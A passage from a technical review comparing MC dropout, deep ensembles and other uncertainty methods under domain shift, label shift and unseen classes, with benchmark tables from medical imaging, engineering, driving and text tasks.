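|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| MC dropout | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 | 0.395 |

MC dropout had the best calibration, and its Brier score became better than the ensemble's once the probability of replacement passed 60%. At that point most of the information in the categories is gone, and the best prediction for many users is close to the overall click rate, which favors a method that becomes cautious. The ensemble also got worse at separating likely clicks from unlikely ones faster than any other method.

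Temperature scaling made the plain network worse. A temperature that suits clean data can evidently be wrong after a shift, so the method's good results on photographs don't guarantee good results on other data.

### Eye scans from another country

Random blur and scrambled categories leave out much of what changes between hospitals. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They used 35,126 American photographs of the retina for training and 2,929 from India for testing. The Indian images were noisier and came from different patients and equipment.

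All the networks had 50 layers. MC dropout used five passes, and each ensemble had three networks. The benchmark also simulated a clinic that refers the most uncertain scans to a doctor and uses the network's predictions for the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, accuracy on the remaining scans should rise.

| Method | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | Accuracy after referring half, US | Accuracy after referring half, India | ECE, US | ECE, India |
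|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 97.4% | 88.1% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 87.6% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

On the American scans, MC dropout was better than the plain network on every measure and slightly better than the deep ensemble. On the Indian scans, its calibration got worse but was still better than the plain network's, and it failed at referral. The half of the American scans it was most confident about contained only about 14% of its errors. In the Indian data, that half contained about 45%, close to the 50% expected from choosing scans at random. For the deep ensemble, the most confident half of the Indian scans contained about 30% of the errors.

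Before any referral, MC dropout distinguished diseased eyes from healthy ones slightly better in India than in the United States. It ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one with probability 0.940 in India and 0.914 in the United States. After it referred half of the Indian scans, the probability for the remaining scans fell to 0.874, and after it referred 70%, to 0.653. The remaining scans included diseased eyes that the network confidently called healthy, or healthy eyes that it confidently called diseased. A hospital that checked performance only before referral would have missed this problem.

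Band and colleagues also used predictive entropy to distinguish Indian scans from American ones. The AUROC was 0.376 for both MC dropout and the plain network, so Indian scans usually had lower entropy than American ones. The deep ensemble scored 0.417. The best method, an ensemble of three networks with a Gaussian distribution over each weight, scored 0.524, barely better than guessing.

Mutual information might have detected the shift better. In the weather data from *Shifts*, ensembles of decision-tree models predicted the type of precipitation, and some of the test data came from climates absent from training. Predictive entropy separated those data from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.834 for mutual information. Entropy was slightly better at identifying unreliable predictions. Those models were not neural networks, and five dropout passes give only a rough estimate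 of mutual information, so these results justify testing it on scans but not assuming that it will work.

The two countries' data also differed in their mix of mild and severe disease, which could have caused the referral problem. To check, Band and colleagues resampled the Indian scans to match the American proportions of each severity grade. Referral improved slightly but remained much worse than on American scans. They conclude that other differences, such as equipment or patient demographics, must contribute.

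Tuning with a small set of labelled local scans helped more. The researchers chose the networks' settings again using 733 Indian scans alongside American ones, without training on the Indian scans. MC dropout's average accuracy on Indian scans across all possible referral rates rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, about the same as the deep ensemble's 90.7%. Some of MC dropout's weakness under domain shift therefore comes from tuning it only on familiar data.

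### More severe disease

MC dropout handled another shift in the same benchmark very well. Band and colleagues trained networks on American scans with at most moderate retinopathy, then tested them on severe cases. The correct label was still "sight-threatening", but the signs of disease were stronger than any in the training set.

MC dropout classified 86.4% of the severe cases correctly, against 74.4% for the plain network and 74.5% for the deep ensemble. Its ECE was 0.06, compared with 0.23 and 0.15. When it referred half of the cases, its accuracy on the rest rose to 99.5%. Every severe case has the same correct label, so a network that over-predicts disease would also score well here. Such a bias probably does not fully explain the result, because MC dropout was also more accurate than both alternatives on the milder scans.

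MC dropout was worse than both at flagging the severe scans as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.349. This is less alarming than the similar figure for the Indian scans, where the network was confident about so many of its errors. A severe case can be easier to diagnose than a borderline one, and if the network recognises it, its uncertainty should be low. Flagging unfamiliar scans and detecting errors conflict in this way under domain shift because a changed input can still be easy to classify correctly.

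### Brain lesions

Training with dropout improved accuracy in the eye-scan study but reduced it in *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a later collection of datasets. One task was to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans by deciding whether each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to a lesion. The training set had only 33 scans, from four places in France and the Netherlands, and the shifted test set had 74 scans from Lausanne, Switzerland.

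Overlap in the table measures how well the predicted lesions match the true ones, adjusted for how much of the brain the lesions occupy. To evaluate the uncertainty estimates, the researchers replaced the voxel predictions with the correct answers a few at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the remaining error. The area under the resulting curve, R-AUC, is lower when the predictions are better or when the wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than the correct ones.

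| Method | Overlap, familiar sites | Overlap, Lausanne | R-AUC, familiar sites | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| Trained with dropout, one pass with it off | 63.9% | 54.4% | 2.66 | 9.71 |
| MC dropout, five passes | 61.8% | 50.1% | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76 | 7.40 |

Training with dropout lowered overlap by 3.7 percentage points at the familiar sites and 1.4 in Lausanne. Leaving dropout on at test time and averaging five passes lowered it by another 2.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. The dropout rate was 0.5, which is high for a network with so few training scans. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small for that rate or the training too unstable. Five passes at that rate also give a noisy average.

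Despite the worse outlines, MC dropout had a better R-AUC than either single-pass method, so its uncertainty was more useful for finding errors. Part of the gain may come from the choice of score, since the single-pass methods used entropy, while MC dropout and the ensembles used a measure of disagreement related to mutual information.

Changing the architecture helped more than MC dropout did. A single network with a transformer had an overlap of 56.8% in Lausanne and an R-AUC of 6.47. Its R-AUC was better than that of the deep ensemble of older networks, and it needed one pass instead of five. An ensemble of five transformer networks reduced the R-AUC to 2.88.

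### Ships in bad weather

The other new task in *Shifts 2.0* was to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, load, the weather and similar measurements. The shifted data differed in wind speed and in time. Time matters because sensors drift and marine growth on the hull changes how much power the ship needs.

Here MC dropout helped a little, reducing the root mean squared error on the shifted data from 1,985 kW for a plain network to 1,954 kW. Combining ten plain networks reduced it to 1,928 kW, and combining ten dropout networks reduced it to 1,925 kW. The four methods ranked in the same order on the joint measure of accuracy and uncertainty.

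Malinin and colleagues then used a physics model of the ship to generate combinations of conditions that rarely occur in practice, such as high speed in severe weather. On these, MC dropout had a larger error than the plain network, 1,526 kW against 1,487 kW, and an ensemble of dropout networks did worse than an ensemble of plain ones. Dropout had helped on the ship's real records, but it did not help on unusual combinations of familiar measurements, where a captain would most want a reliable estimate.

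### Rain, fog and snow on the road

The best place for dropout layers may depend on the shift. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) trained three kinds of image network on 25,248 cropped photographs of American traffic. The networks had to classify the one main object in each crop, such as a car, pedestrian or traffic light, and draw a box around it. The test sets included German streets, Canadian snow, simulated rain and fog at two strengths, and unusual members of known classes, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down.

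The study compared five-network ensembles with 20 passes of MC dropout in four positions: throughout the network, throughout the final, decision-making layers, only at the start of those layers, or only before the output. Dropout in the early layers helped most with rain, while fog and unusual objects required dropout near the end. One plausible reason is that rain streaks disrupt small edges and textures, whereas an unusual object such as a concrete mixer has ordinary edges in an unfamiliar arrangement.

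Dropout at the start of the final group was very efficient for classifying objects but did not work well for drawing bounding boxes. Diet and colleagues conclude that carefully placed dropout can be an efficient approximation to an ensemble. However, a car meets both rain and fog, and a designer who chooses the dropout position after seeing the test results will overestimate how well it will work in other weather.

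Heavy rain did more damage to classification, and heavy fog did more damage to bounding-box prediction. In heavy rain, accuracy could fall below 80% and the average error in the box coordinates could exceed 10 pixels on an image 256 pixels wide. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newest of the three architectures, was the most robust across all the shifts and uncertainty methods. As with the brain scans, the choice of network and the choice of uncertainty estimate both mattered.

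### Text in new languages

More recently, in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) adapted a multilingual version of BERT to classify text as simple or complex. They trained it on Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian text, then tested it under domain shift on encyclopedia articles and news, including text in Catalan, Italian and Spanish. Its average F1 score fell from 0.83 on familiar data to 0.68 on the encyclopedia articles and 0.67 on the news.

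On familiar data, declining to classify the 10% of texts with the lowest softmax confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. MC dropout, with d = 0.3 and 20 passes, clearly outperformed softmax on only one of the measures, and all the methods that used it took about 13 times as long.

In tests on Catalan and Spanish under shift, rejecting uncertain texts helped less, and less consistently, for every method. Scores based on MC dropout's average prediction, such as predictive entropy, remained comparatively reliable, while the variance across passes and mutual information were less so. Scores that measure how far a text's internal representation lies from the training data also varied widely, and using them to reject texts sometimes lowered F1.

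Khallaf and Sharoff therefore recommend softmax for familiar data in well-resourced languages and prefer MC dropout when the language or domain changes. The advice is reasonable, but class frequencies also changed in their experiment. About a third of the training texts were complex, compared with about half of the Spanish and Catalan ones, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

The result may also not carry over to today's larger language models, which developers often adapt by freezing the original weights and training small added layers called adapters. If dropout acts only inside the adapters, the masks vary only the adapters' contribution. A confident mistake that comes from the frozen weights should therefore appear in every pass, a weakness similar to that of last-layer dropout.

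### Deep ensembles at equal cost

Ensembles usually perform better in these comparisons, but "equal computation" can refer to prediction or training. Five full dropout passes take about the same computation as running an ensemble of five networks of the same size, although the ensemble needs five training runs instead of one. Computation per scan may matter most to a hospital that processes millions of scans, while a small laboratory may be able to afford only one training run.

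The brain-lesion task offers the clearest comparison at equal test-time computation, and there five plain networks beat five dropout passes on both overlap and uncertainty. The 2019 photograph benchmark gave MC dropout more computation, with 128 passes against an ensemble of ten networks, but the ensemble still had the better Brier score on both datasets. Cutting MC dropout to ten passes would have changed little, since adding passes beyond about five brought only small gains. Most of the ensemble's gains also came from the first five networks.

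The methods are harder to compare at equal training compute. Ovadia and colleagues trained versions of their CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters, so each pass took roughly four times as much compute. Neither the wide plain network nor the wide dropout network was more accurate or better calibrated than its smaller version under medium or strong distortion. This result suggests that the ensemble's advantage comes from training separate networks and not simply from having more weights. But we can't infer from it how MC dropout would compare with an ensemble of smaller networks that together used only as much training compute as one full-size network.

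MC dropout can still be the better choice when dropout also improves the network. On the American eye scans, one dropout network with five passes was more accurate and better calibrated than three networks without dropout, and it needed only a third of the training runs. Its lead was large on severe retinopathy.

Combining dropout with ensembling gave uneven results. An ensemble of three dropout networks, with five passes each, was the most accurate method on American eye scans and on severe cases. On Indian scans, it was no better than a single dropout network at deciding which cases to refer. After referring half of those scans, it was 88.0% accurate, compared with 92.4% for an ensemble of three plain networks. It also needed 15 passes per scan, while the plain ensemble needed three.

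## Label shift in the strict sense: changed class frequencies

In the eye-scan and text comparisons, class frequencies changed along with the inputs. If only the frequencies change, no single input looks unusual. The forward passes depend on the scan, the trained weights and the dropout masks, none of which shows how common the disease is at the new hospital. The same scan would therefore give the same spread across masks at either hospital, although the correct probability of disease differs.

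Even a perfect posterior would not reflect a change in class frequencies, so a better uncertainty estimate would not solve this problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) likewise points out that an ideal classifier loses calibration when these frequencies change.

### Correcting a prediction for new frequencies

If someone knows the new frequencies, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. As before, p describes the old hospital and q the new one. Bayes' rule gives the appearance of class y at each:

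p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x | y) = q(y | x) q(x) / q(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for q(y | x) gives

q(y | x) = [p(x) / q(x)] × [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y | x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each class probability by its weight, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), and renormalises.

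Suppose a disease becomes more common, rising from 10% of patients to 50%. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the disease and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for its absence. A prediction of 0.30 becomes

(0.30 × 5) / (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 0.56) = 0.79

If half of the dropout masks gave this patient a probability of 0.25 and half gave 0.35 before the class frequencies changed, they give the same values afterward. The standard deviation is still 0.05, although the average is now wrong by almost 0.5.

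The correction also changes which patients are uncertain:

| Network's probability of disease | Corrected probability | Entropy before correction | Entropy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.611 | 0.508 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

A department that rereads the scans with the highest predictive entropy would choose the patient with a predicted probability of 0.50, whose diagnosis is now fairly clear, and skip the one at 0.10, who is now as likely to have the disease as not.

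With MC dropout, one can correct the average prediction, or correct each pass and then average the results. For passes of 0.25 and 0.35, both methods give 0.79. Passes of 0.05 and 0.55 also average 0.30, but correcting each one gives 0.32 and 0.92, which average 0.62. The formula requires probabilities that were calibrated at the old hospital. If 30% of the old patients with an average prediction of 0.30 had the disease, then the average is the probability to correct, and 0.79 is the right answer.

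### Average uncertainty is a poor alarm

Label shift can change the average uncertainty over a batch, even though it can't be detected from the uncertainty on a single input. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, note that under label shift any quantity computed from the input keeps its distribution within each class, even if the computation is random. This includes uncertainty scores from dropout masks. If u(y) is the average score for class y and q(y) is the frequency of that class, the batch average is the sum of q(y)u(y) over the classes, and only changes in q(y) can change it.

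If the average uncertainty score is 0.2 for healthy patients and 0.5 for sick ones, a rise in disease frequency from 10% to 50% raises the batch average from 0.23 to 0.35. If the two scores were swapped, so that healthy scans were the harder ones, the same rise would lower the average from 0.47 to 0.35. If both classes were equally hard, the batch average would not change. With three or more classes, many different mixtures give the same average. A blurry new scanner could also raise the average without any change in disease frequency.

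The frequencies of the predicted labels are a better sign of label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their correction method, these frequencies change if and only if the true class frequencies change. In 2018 they tested this by removing some of the fives from a network's MNIST training data and comparing its outputs on validation and test images. The test detected the shift almost as well as a comparison of the true labels would have. It can also respond to other kinds of shift, so a positive result does not establish the cause.

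### Estimating the new frequencies

A hospital often does not know how common a disease has become, but it has new scans without diagnoses. Three methods estimate the new class frequencies from these scans.

**Confusion-matrix inversion** starts from the network's known error rates. Suppose it flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at the old hospital. If it flags 45% of patients at the new hospital, the share of sick patients, π, must satisfy

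0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45

so π = 0.5. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations, which Lipton and colleagues solve by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. Their method assumes that each class looks the same as before, that every class in the new data occurred in training, and that the matrix is invertible. The network can be inaccurate or badly calibrated.

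The estimate can be very noisy if the network barely separates the classes. With the error rates above, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients changes π by 1.4 points. If the network flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the same error would change π by 10 points. Inversion can also give negative weights, which Lipton and colleagues set to zero.

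**Regularised weight estimation** reduces this noise. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, estimate θ = w − 1, the departure of the weights from no shift. Let C be the estimated confusion matrix and b the difference between the new predicted-label frequencies and the old ones. They choose the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

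where Δ reflects the likely error in C. The second term pulls the estimate towards no shift. They then use the weights 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 (ignore the estimate) and 1 (trust it fully). In the disease example, λ = 0.5 would give weights of 3 and 0.78, and a prediction of 0.30 would become 0.62 instead of 0.79.

The method makes mostly the same assumptions as inversion, but its error bound does not require a minimum sample size and allows small departures from label shift. In a test on MNIST with 1,000 labelled training examples, the best λ depended on the number of unlabelled test images. With very few, it was best not to correct at all. An intermediate λ worked best between 10 and 500, and above 1,000 it was best to trust the estimate fully. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues retrained the classifier with the weights, although one can also apply them directly to its outputs. They caution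 that the unweighted classifier sometimes beat both correction methods, and that real data usually violate the label-shift assumption.

Such a violation can make the correction harmful. If a new scanner made the network flag 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%, while disease prevalence stayed at 10%, the network would flag 26% of all patients. Inversion with the old error rates would estimate prevalence at 23%, and the correction would wrongly raise every patient's predicted probability of disease.

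**Expectation maximisation (EM)** uses the predicted probabilities instead of only the predicted labels. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), give these steps:

1. Start with the old class frequencies as the estimate.
2. Correct every prediction with the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate.
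4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

In the example above, a calibrated network that could distinguish only flagged from unflagged patients would give them disease probabilities of 0.47 and 0.024 at the old hospital. With 45% of the new patients flagged, the estimated frequency of the disease rises from 10% to 22%, then 35%, 42% and 46%, and eventually reaches 50%.

Saerens and colleagues assume that each class looks the same in the new dataset, that this dataset is large enough and that the network's probabilities are reasonably accurate. They tested small networks trained on equal numbers from two classes. On a diabetes dataset where one class had a true frequency of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% and inversion 31.3%. Correcting the network's probabilities with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% achieved with the true frequency. On artificial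 data whose class frequencies had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy very slightly, so they recommend first testing whether the frequencies have changed.

### Why calibration matters

Suppose the network in the example were so overconfident that it gave every flagged patient a probability of 1 and every other patient 0. Multiplying by weights and renormalising leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so EM's estimate at the new hospital would be 45%, the share of patients flagged. At the old hospital its estimate would be 17% instead of 10%, falsely indicating an outbreak. Inversion would still give the right answer at both hospitals because it uses the measured error rates.

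Garg and colleagues prove that EM converges to the true frequencies if the network is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. In a simple two-class case, they show the error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the calibration error. Their proof requires the whole list of class probabilities to be calibrated, which is stricter than a low ECE for the top label.

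Temperature scaling may not be enough, since Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that it often left some classes with systematically high or low probabilities. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant to each class's score to correct this bias. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10 under a large shift, with 8,000 labelled validation images and 8,000 test images. Inversion and regularised estimation used probabilities rather than predicted labels.

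| Calibration | EM | Inversion | Regularised estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

Calibration turned EM from by far the worst of the three methods into by far the best, but hardly affected the other two. Alexandari and colleagues also reduced the share of healthy eyes in a diabetic retinopathy dataset from 73% to 50%. EM then raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration, 2.7 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with bias-corrected temperature scaling.

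MC dropout could therefore help indirectly: its average predictions are often better calibrated than those from a single pass, which could make them a better starting point for EM. But the model can also be calibrated on held-out labelled data without the extra passes, and the eye-scan results below suggest that averaging adds little once this is done.

### Setting aside uncertain eye scans

Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, tested dropout uncertainty directly under label shift. They took an existing network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe) and split 3,514 held-out images into a calibration set and an evaluation set in 30 ways. To simulate a sicker population, they included each healthy image once, each mild case twice, each moderate case five times and each more severe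 case eight times, using flipped and rotated copies.

They then set aside the 30% of images with the highest uncertainty and graded the rest. One uncertainty score was the variance, over 100 dropout passes, of the probability of the most likely grade. Another was the entropy of the predicted probabilities from an ordinary pass. Their own method used calibrated probabilities to estimate how much removing each image would improve weighted kappa, the performance measure. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement with the true grades and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises each error by the square of the number of grades it is off by. All the results below use calibrated predictions, and the correction uses class frequencies estimated by EM.

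| Images set aside | Kappa, no shift | Kappa, shift, uncorrected | Kappa, shift, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.732 | 0.782 |
| 30% by dropout variance | 0.654 | 0.753 | 0.791 |
| 30% by entropy | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| 30% by estimated gain in kappa | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.856 |

Under the shift, correcting for the changed class frequencies and grading every image gave a kappa of 0.782, while setting aside 30% of the images by dropout variance without the correction gave 0.753. After the correction, setting aside images by dropout variance raised kappa by 0.009, compared with 0.061 for entropy, which needs one forward pass instead of 100.

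The large drop in kappa, from 0.810 to 0.654 without any shift, is hard to interpret. Kappa compares a network's errors with those expected by chance, so it can fall when the remaining images are mostly healthy, even if the network grades most of them correctly. Choosing images by entropy also lowered kappa. The result shows that dropout variance is a bad way to choose images if the goal is a high kappa, but it doesn't show that dropout variance fails to find errors.

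Averaging the predictions from 100 dropout passes barely helped. With every image graded, kappa was 0.811 without the shift, 0.731 with it and 0.784 after correction, each within 0.002 of the single-pass value.

Shrikumar and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, then tested them on twice as many negative reviews as positive ones. They measured the share of positive reviews found when the network correctly rejected 99% of negative ones. Setting aside 30% of the reviews by dropout variance raised this share from 36% to 46%, and to 58% with corrected probabilities. Using distance from a probability of 0.5 instead, which needs only one pass, gave slightly lower shares of 44% and 56%. On photographs of cats and dogs, however, dropout variance did worse than distance from 0.5, at 45% against 52% after correction.

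These networks are old, but later work also suggests that the frequency correction is the more important step. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used MC dropout, entropy and the margin between the top two classes to choose images for labelling. Correcting for label shift improved the results by a similar amount with each score. More recent research has concentrated on estimating the class frequencies. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates frequencies that keep changing, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports consistently better estimates than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Like the older methods, the 2026 method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, so it can use the average from MC dropout or an ordinary softmax output.

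## Unseen classes and unrelated datasets

Correcting for changed class frequencies cannot help with a disease absent from training. The network has no output for it, so reweighting the outputs only moves probability from one wrong answer to another. A good uncertainty score would at least flag the scan for a doctor. MC dropout usually flags unseen classes better than chance, but its success varies widely between classes. A single pass often does as well.

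### Why a new disease can look familiar

Suppose the classifier for healthy lungs, pneumonia and collapsed lung receives a scan of a lung tumour. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so its most uncertain prediction is one third for each label, which has an entropy of 1.10 nats.

Whether the network gives that answer depends on the features it has learned. Training favours features that help separate the three known classes. White patches in the lung separate pneumonia from the other two, so the network learns to respond to them. A sharp edge around the patch might separate a tumour from pneumonia, but the training set contains no tumours, so learning does not specifically favour keeping that information.

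The tumour also appears as a white patch, so the network may give it almost the same features as pneumonia. The scan then falls in the pneumonia region, far from any boundary with another class. If 20 units respond to the patch and each adds 0.3 to the pneumonia score, that score is 6. With the other two scores at zero, the softmax gives pneumonia a probability of 0.995.

Dropout hardly changes this, because every mask uses the same trained weights and removes only a few of the 20 units. With d = 0.1 and the usual rescaling, the pneumonia score has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so most masks give pneumonia a probability between 0.988 and 0.998. This is the earlier input C, on which all masks agree. Dropout in earlier layers also varies the features, but it cannot restore edge information that the trained weights discard.

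A new class is easier to detect if it produces few of the learned features or a mixture of them. A knee scan might leave all three scores near zero. A disease that resembles both pneumonia and a collapsed lung might raise two scores about equally, and dropping a few units can then change which class scores highest. But an unclear scan of a known disease can have the same effect.

### Very distant inputs

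Inputs far from the training data may be no easier to detect than a tumour. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove in *Know Your Limits* that a ReLU classifier's uncertainty eventually stops changing as one feature of an input, such as a blood test result, increases without limit while the others stay fixed.

As noted earlier, a straight path away from the data eventually stays inside one of the regions where a ReLU network is linear. There, the class scores are

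f(x) = Vx + a

where each entry of V is the rate at which one feature changes one class's score. If V has no zero entries, every score goes to plus or minus infinity as the feature grows. The softmax then saturates and the predicted probabilities approach fixed values. If the feature changes every class's score at a different rate, one class ends up with a probability of 1.

The theorem extends to averages over dropout masks. Each mask defines a network with its own regions and its own V. If none of these matrices has a zero entry in the region where the path ends, each mask's prediction approaches a fixed value. The average prediction, variance across masks, predictive entropy and mutual information then also approach fixed values.

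These scores need not level off near zero. Suppose that, far along the path, 80% of masks give class 1 a probability of 1 and the rest give class 2 a probability of 1. The average prediction is then (0.8, 0.2), and predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0.50 nats, which might well be high enough to flag the input. If every mask chooses class 1, both scores are zero. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the final level depends on how much the networks disagree, but leave the exact relationship open. If it does, that would favour separately trained networks over dropout masks.

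Their experiments used a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large regions of constant uncertainty extending away from the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble trained to make its members differ. In regression, however, the spread of a ReLU network's predictions usually keeps growing with distance from the data. A classifier's scores can spread out in the same way, but the softmax compresses them into probabilities.

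The condition on V can fail because moving parallel to a decision boundary may leave the prediction unchanged, or because a mask may cut every connection between a feature and a class score. In one of the paper's plots for a single network, about 6.3% of points had a V with at least one zero. The theorem also fits blood tests better than photographs, since a pixel has a maximum brightness. The tumour is a problem because it lies close to the training data, and the theorem does not apply to it.

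### Held-out topics and bacteria

Researchers can test a model on unseen classes that resemble its training classes by leaving some classes out of training. If the correct label is missing altogether, a confident answer is always a mistake. The severe eye scans in Band and colleagues' benchmark are a borderline case, because the severity grades were new but the label "sight-threatening" still applied, so low uncertainty was often appropriate.

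In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small text network on ten of the 20 Newsgroups topics, then tested it on the other ten and on unrelated text from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a corpus for language models. MC dropout used a dropout rate of d = 0.1 and five forward passes. The plain network was 95.5% accurate on the topics it was trained on.

Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated text, followed by the unseen topics and then the familiar ones. MC dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than the plain network did, but only the deep ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unseen topics. Last-layer dropout was worse than the plain network because it gave more confident wrong answers, especially on unrelated text.

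In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 unseen classes to the test data. Accuracy on the known classes was about 80%. MC dropout with a dropout rate of 0.2 beat temperature scaling, last-layer dropout and the plain network, but the deep ensemble was clearly the best. Even the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9.

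Accuracy on confident predictions depends partly on how much of the test data comes from unseen classes. Suppose a network is highly confident about 600 of 1,000 familiar sequences and gets 570 of them right. If it is also highly confident about 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences, its accuracy on confident predictions is 570/900, or 63%. With only 100 unfamiliar sequences and the same rate of false confidence, it would be 570/630, or 90%. A laboratory that rarely encounters new bacteria would therefore see fewer confident errors, even if its network were no better at recognising new bacteria.

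### Half of ImageNet against the other half

In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran a much larger test called UIMNET. They used features from an existing network to arrange the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a tree by visual similarity, then split the tree at its root. They trained on 266 classes from one side and used 266 from the other as unseen classes. All the images came from ImageNet, so a network could not identify the unseen classes simply from a difference in camera or image format.

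The table shows results for 50-layer networks with predictive entropy as the score. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz set the alarm threshold to accept 95% of familiar validation images. MC dropout used ten passes and dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.2. MIMO is a single network trained to classify several images at once. At test time, it receives copies of the same image and averages its predictions.

| Method | AUROC | Familiar images accepted | Unseen-class images flagged |
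|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.869 | 94.1% | 38.2% |
| MC dropout | 0.859 | 94.2% | 35.7% |
| MIMO | 0.871 | 94.2% | 40.3% |
| Five plain networks | 0.874 | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Five dropout networks | 0.872 | 94.0% | 37.3% |

MC dropout was no better than a plain network. Its AUROC was slightly lower, but temperature scaling reduced the difference from 0.010 to 0.003, so this is not strong evidence that it is worse. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz explain that tuning let most methods behave like ordinary training. For instance, with a dropout rate as low as 0.05, the masks may change the predictions very little.

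Entropy was the best score by a wide margin. Scores specific to each method did poorly, including the mutual information between dropout passes. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that mutual information isolates the uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Ten passes at a low dropout rate may give a weak, noisy estimate, but the theory in the first example also predicts that mutual information will do poorly, because a new class can look familiar under every dropout mask.

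A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 can still miss most cases of an unseen class and raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 scans show a new disease, and MC dropout flags scans at the same rates as it did here. It would flag about 36 of those 100 scans and miss the other 64. It would also flag about 574 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of flagged scans would show the new disease.

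The benchmark may also be easier than it looks, because the last split in the similarity tree separates the two most distinct groups. Most unseen classes are therefore probably less similar to the known ones than a tumour is to pneumonia. Larger networks helped, with the 50-layer network flagging many more unseen-class images than an 18-layer one.

### Imagined movements

MC dropout's best recent result comes from *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026), a study of brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands. Such a system might be trained on the signals for moving the left hand, right hand and feet, and then receive one for moving the tongue. If it classifies that signal as one of the three movements, it could trigger an unwanted command.

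The study used three datasets with four classes each, and trained a separate network for each combination of person and held-out class. MC dropout averaged the predictions from 50 passes and used the entropy of that average as its uncertainty score. The deep ensemble had five networks. The table gives median AUROCs for detecting the held-out class.

| Method | Imagined movements, 9 people | Actual movements, 12 people | Imagined movements, 62 people |
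|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one pass | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| MC dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
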